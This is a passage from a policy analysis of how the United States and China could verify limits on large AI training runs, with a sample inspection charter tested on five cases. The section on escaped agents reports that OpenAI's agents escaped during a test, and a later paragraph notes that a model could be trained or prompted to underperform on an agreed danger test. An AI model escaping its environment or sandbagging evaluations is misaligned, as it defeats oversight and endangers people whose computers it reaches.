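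The 2025 report on COVID-19 may be an example of this. The advisory group's Chinese, Russian and Cambodian members asked the WHO not to list them as authors. They may simply have disagreed with the science, but scientists who serve in a "personal capacity" can still face pressure from their employers and governments.

American inspectors would not be wholly independent either, since a president can dismiss many officials and reward others. But they could go to court, Congress or a newspaper, which their Chinese colleagues could not safely do.

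This matters most if the agreement relies on people to report on their own country. Chinese evaluators' reports on Chinese laboratories would then be weak evidence for Washington, however able the evaluators were. It matters much less if each side inspects the other, as Argentina and Brazil do, because inspectors' national loyalty then helps. But loyalty also makes leaks more likely, and American officials already accuse China of stealing AI technology, so Chinese inspectors should see only what the agreed checks require. Beijing would want the same limit on American inspectors because of how the United States used its access in Iraq.

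### Lessons from earlier cooperation

In a paper published by the Safe AI Forum in November 2026, Shih and colleagues start from the record of past cooperation and discuss the possibilities and limits of verification between the United States and China. They conclude that the two countries need to develop verification tools in a way that both trust. They stress that the available methods vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and contact with governments and companies. The paper is itself a small example of such cooperation, but it does not bind either government.

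Saad Siddiqui, one of its twelve authors, had already co-written a paper on which kinds of AI safety research rivals could safely share. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) judged work on verification to be well suited, and cited the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites. The two governments had argued for years over whether the other was exceeding a 150-kiloton limit on tests, and over whose method of measurement to trust. Two years later they signed a protocol on how to verify the limit, and the 1974 treaty that set it took effect.

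American and Chinese engineers could do something similar with power meters and job records before their governments agree on any cap. Each side would run an old, unimportant model in one of its own data centres, declare how much compute it used, and let the other side's engineers measure it with their own equipment. Both sides would learn how large the errors are without revealing anything valuable. If a meter could be off by 30%, for example, negotiators would know not to write a treaty that depended on differences of 10%.

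From 1994, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on arms control and on safeguarding nuclear material, and in 1998 they demonstrated ways to guard and account for the material at an institute near Beijing. The programme ended the next year, after a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, even though the safeguards work did not depend on those designs. A similar accusation could end a joint AI experiment, so the experiment should use equipment and models that neither side would mind losing, and both governments should publish beforehand exactly what their engineers will share.

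## A sample charter, tested on five hard cases

Once American and Chinese engineers have tried out meters and job records together, their governments could base a first charter on them. The charter below is this reference's own illustration, and neither government has proposed it. It sets up a body to check a single rule, which bars training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP at a declared site without notice to the other side. Runs may go ahead after notice, so the rule restricts companies far less than a cap would.

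Published proposals suggest this is a plausible place to start. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* lists rules that rival states might accept, including one that would require developers to report AI systems during and after training. Before the September talks, the Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommended starting with a narrow definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase from a Chinese state television post, and widening it over time.

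### The narrow charter

1. *Mandate.* The body checks one statement: the host gave 30 days' notice of every training run that passed 10²⁷ FLOP at a declared site. Further training of the same model counts towards the total. Inspectors gain no new powers through habit, and each new kind of check needs a protocol that both governments accept.
2. *Sites and quota.* Each government lists every data centre with more than 5,000 advanced chips, whoever owns it. Each may inspect ten of the other's listed sites a year at a day's notice, without giving a reason.
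3. *Access.* Inspectors may count chips, read power meters and open job records, which they pick at random with a preference for the largest jobs. They may ask the host's engineers to repeat part of a declared job while they read the meter. They never see weights, code, training data or customers' names. The host may cover anything else, but must then show in some other way that it is not hiding a large run.
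4. *Staff.* Each government chooses, pays and can recall its own inspectors, who work only in the other country. Either government may reject particular people. A small secretariat, half from each country, plans the visits. Inspectors wait two years after leaving before they join an AI company.
5. *Findings.* Both sides sign a form that gives the numbers and one of three conclusions: consistent with the rule, inconsistent with it, or unable to conclude. A joint commission has two weeks to settle a dispute. Either government may then publish the conclusion with the host's reply. If a host keeps inspectors out of a site for seven days, the other government may close a site of similar size and stop giving notice of its own runs.
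6. *Promises.* Inspectors do not direct or hamper the work, though they may warn the company's duty officer and both governments of a danger to people or computers outside. Governments use the findings for nothing else, including export controls. Nobody uses the body to test models' political answers or recruit informers. Neither government obstructs inspectors, blinds satellites that watch the sites or breaks into systems that control training.
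7. *Term.* The body lasts five years. The compute threshold falls to a third of its level every January unless both governments agree to hold it.
8. *Renewal.* The charter continues for another five years unless one government objects in writing at least a year before it ends. Inspections go on until the last day.
9. *Closing.* Either government may leave early on 12 months' notice, with its reasons and a final count of its chips, which it keeps. The two sides read the meters together, leave the seals in place and destroy the raw records, except for one encrypted copy in a neutral country. Secrecy and the inspectors' legal immunity outlast the charter.

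The site list includes data centres with as few as 5,000 chips because several of them could share a run, even though one alone would need more than six years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

Power meters alone would be a weak check on the rule. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements on an older Nvidia chip to estimate how much hidden computation could escape detection in a record of power use. In the worst case it was more than the machine's whole declared capacity. When the checker could also re-run the declared work under observed conditions, the figure fell to about 6% at best. A site with 100,000 of the chips in the earlier examples performs about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so a 6% margin would leave room for 1.9 × 10²⁶, well under the threshold. Clause 3 therefore lets inspectors ask for a job to be repeated. But the host's engineers would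 run the repeat, so inspectors could not be sure it was the same program, and the true margin would be wider.

The charter is also short enough for two presidents to agree on directly. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris told Shapira that a treaty is "a non-starter" because the Senate would have to ratify it. Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which has assessed AI risks for the US government, expects Trump and Xi to make a deal after an AI incident that kills people. But Congress would still have to pass a law to give the inspectors access.

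### The broad charter

The alternative combines the whole-lab inspection that AI Frontiers proposes with ideas from the AI Futures Project's scenario *Plan A*. In that scenario, an agreement between the United States and China delays superintelligence until 2040 and makes all AI research public. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that every advanced AI chip in the scenario goes to a data centre that both countries audit.

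| Clause | Precedent for the narrow charter | The broad charter |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which adds checks only by consent | Prevent dangerous AI development |
| Sites and quota | New START's short-notice visits | All frontier companies and large data centres, with inspectors always present |
| Access | Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the INF missile sensor | Read-only access to messages, code, logs and chip use |
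| Staff | INF inspections and ABACC | The same two nationalities, working inside the companies |
| Findings | The Standing Consultative Commission, and the 2020 American law on Chinese audits | Inspectors may also forbid a model's release or a kind of training |
| Promises | INFCIRC/153, the OPCW's secrecy rules, Article 2(7) of the UN Charter and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | The same promises, with sabotage in reserve if access ends |
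| Term | New START's five-year extension, and the separate end dates in the 2015 Iran deal | Ten years |
| Renewal | No direct precedent, but a response to the vetoes that ended two UN panels | A new agreement |
| Closing | The Outer Space Treaty's 12 months' notice, and inspectors' immunity under the Chemical Weapons Convention | A state that leaves gives up its larger chip clusters, as in the MIRI draft |

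The broad charter would take much longer to set up. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A needs declarations and new equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, and by the project's own assessment, much of the technical work has not started or is behind schedule.

Its long term is also a risk if inspectors are there to enforce a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that stop advancing while their stocks of chips keep growing. The longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly resumed work could reach the frozen frontier, and the less time the other would have to respond. In the paper's example, the trailing country needs 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the start, but only 5.7 months two years later. The monitoring needed to deter cheating grows as that time shrinks,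 and after 18.9 months it costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Cooperation could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much, but could not begin if monitoring cost twice as much. Gan assumes most of the model's values for illustration, so the dates mean little by themselves, but the mechanism is a good reason not to leave a pause unreviewed for ten years.

### A run that the host calls military

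Suppose a company gives notice of a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and when inspectors arrive, the host government says the run is for its army and turns them away. The claim could well be true. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says the Chinese army has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. American AI companies also sell to the Pentagon.

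The narrow charter has no military exception, but inspectors would learn only how many chips the run used and for how long, which should make it easier for the host to let them in. *AI Verification*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a similar point about inspecting systems that contain AI, arguing that a limited scope protects the parts the rules do not cover. If the host still refused, inspectors would report that they could not reach a conclusion, and after seven days the other government could close a site of similar size to inspection. The host would gain some secrecy but lose access to that site. But a government that wanted to end the inspections could call one site after another military until neither side had any left to visit.

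Under the broad charter, inspectors could demand to see all of the company's work, including its work for the army. The host would almost certainly refuse, and because the same staff and computers serve civilian and military customers, it might have to close the whole company to them. The country with less military work in its commercial laboratories would gain, since it could keep them open without revealing much and blame the other country for refusing.

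### A charge of passing on trade secrets

Suppose a Chinese company adopts an unusual training method three months after Chinese inspectors visited the American company that invented it, and Washington blames an inspector. Relations are bad enough for this to happen. According to the Center for American Progress, the US government issued a cybersecurity warning in September about Chinese distillation of American models.

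Under the narrow charter, the secretariat could compare the method with the signed form and the list of records the inspector opened. Inspectors never see code, so the accusation would probably fail within days. An accusation about a smaller secret, such as how efficiently a company uses its chips, would be more plausible, and Washington could then reject that inspector for future visits.

Under the broad charter, nobody could clear the inspector of a leak, because the inspector could have read the company's code and messages. If spies can already steal most secrets, as AI Frontiers argues, they would also cause most of the leaks, but inspectors would be suspects in all of them. For example, if 20 secrets leaked in a year and spies had taken 19, inspectors might still have seen all 20. The rival's companies would benefit from a real leak, while a government looking for an excuse to leave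 could use a false accusation.

### A cheaper model that matches the leaders

If training efficiency triples each year, the rate cited earlier, a run of 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP could match this year's 10²⁷ FLOP run within 12 months, and the company would not have to tell anyone. Even much stricter proposals depend on this rate. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, by members of a research group that wants to stop production of chips that can train frontier models, says such a pause could last a decade or more, depending partly on how fast training becomes more efficient.

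The company may well be Chinese. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow closely. Chinese companies distill American models, and they can also do more with the same compute by adopting methods that American companies have already proved.

Inspectors under the narrow charter would correctly report that nobody had broken the rule, even though the other government had received no notice of the most important model. The yearly cut in the threshold would help, and neither government could block it alone, but it would not cover a run that began before the January cut. The cuts would also add to the inspectors' work. After three cuts the threshold would be 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which about 1,200 chips could reach in a year, so the site list would have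 to include data centres less than a quarter the size of the smallest on the original list.

Under the broad charter, inspectors reading code and test results could notice the new method and restrict it before the company used it on a large scale. They would also learn how it works. In Gan's example, about 81% of the trailing country's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Chinese inspectors in an American laboratory could therefore help their own country's companies catch up, a drawback of inspection that the model leaves out.

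### Agents that escape during a test

OpenAI's agents did this in July, and recent writing on a slowdown often begins with such an event. For example, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) includes a scenario that starts after a "warning shot".

An inspector under the narrow charter would see an escape only by luck, because the job is to read meters and records. An inspector who did notice one could only give a warning, but it could be valuable. Lee and Hedlin (2026) point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Washington might therefore first hear of an American accident from a Chinese inspector. It might also struggle to judge the warning. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of the main federal agency for testing AI at $15 million,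 compared with nearly $90 million for its British counterpart.

Inspectors under the broad charter would be reading the agents' logs and might stop the escape in time, protecting everyone whose computers the agents could reach. But they might also misread the logs. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, speaking to VOA, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. In the first hour, an accident and an attack could leave similar logs, and an inspector who mistook an accident for an attack on his own country would report it home as one. If he halted the work by mistake, the company's rivals would gain.

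### Renewal during a tariff dispute

Governments already discuss trade and AI together. In his speech of 10 November, Bessent described both the AI dialogue and planned tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction, according to The Straits Times. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. Such a threat might secure a signature but weaken the agreement later. If China had signed to protect its trade, an American tariff imposed for an unrelated reason would remove much of its motive to stay.

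Under the narrow charter, either government could object to renewal and offer to withdraw the objection in return for lower tariffs. Inspections would continue for at least a year while they bargained. Having only one renewal date also makes it less likely that a renewal falls during a tariff dispute. If serious disputes were under way in 30% of years, independently each year, a body with yearly renewals would have an 83% chance of at least one renewal falling during a dispute over five years (1 − 0.7⁵), against 30% for a body with a single renewal. The government that needed the inspections less would have more bargaining power, but neither would lose much information if inspections ended.

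The broad charter comes up for renewal only once every ten years, but a government could shut its laboratories to inspectors during any dispute. By then the other side would rely on inspections for most of what it knew about its rival's AI, so it would concede more to keep the laboratories open. If talks failed, the fallback AI Frontiers describes is export controls and sabotage, so a quarrel over tariffs could lead to cyberattacks on training runs.

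### Results, and where the aims conflict

In the table, a body is credible if an outside government would have good reason to rely on its findings, bounded if its work stays within limits that both sides can identify, and trusted if both sides would probably keep admitting inspectors. The entries are judgements, and several could change under a new government in either country.

| Case | Charter | Credible | Bounded | Trusted | Who gains |
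|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military run | Narrow | Partly | Yes | Partly | The host, for a time |
| | Broad | No | No | No | The country with less military work in its companies |
| Trade secrets | Narrow | Yes | Yes | Partly | An innocent inspector |
| | Broad | Partly | Partly | No | A government that wants to leave |
| Cheaper model | Narrow | No | Yes | Partly | The more efficient developer |
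| | Broad | Yes | Partly | Partly | The trailing country |
| Escaped agents | Narrow | Partly | Yes | Yes | Owners of outside computers, if the warning comes in time |
| | Broad | Yes | Partly | Partly | The same owners, and the company's rivals |
| Tariff dispute | Narrow | Yes | Yes | Partly | The side that needs inspections less, slightly |
| | Broad | Partly | Yes | No | The same side, by much more |

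The narrow charter does worst in the case of the cheaper model, where the body's limits make it less credible. A wider mandate would help, and it need not give inspectors access to the model itself. The governments could add a protocol that requires notice of any model that does as well on an agreed test as one already notified. The company would run the test, and inspectors would check the job records to confirm that it had. A test of a specific danger, such as skill at cyberattacks, would be easier for Beijing to accept than one of general ability, because Beijing says it wants to separate security threats from technological competition. The protocol's main weakness is that a company could train or prompt a model to do badly on the test, and inspectors without access to the model would probably not notice.

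When agents escape, credibility and trust conflict, because a company can ignore an inspector who only warns but will fear one who can halt its work. Temporarily widening access might be enough. After a confirmed escape, inspectors could read the company's logs of that incident for 30 days. This would give the joint body a part in the post-incident review that IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes. A host government worried about liability might refuse, so the charter should treat refusal the same as barring inspectors from a site.

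The military case is harder to fix. If the charter exempted military runs, a host could call any run military, but without an exemption the two armies would have to admit each other's officials, which neither is likely to do. Before signing, each government could name two military sites where inspectors would only read a meter outside the building. Any later claim that a site was military would count as a refusal. Because a meter alone can rule out so little, each side would have to accept that it could not check for unannounced runs at the other's two sites.
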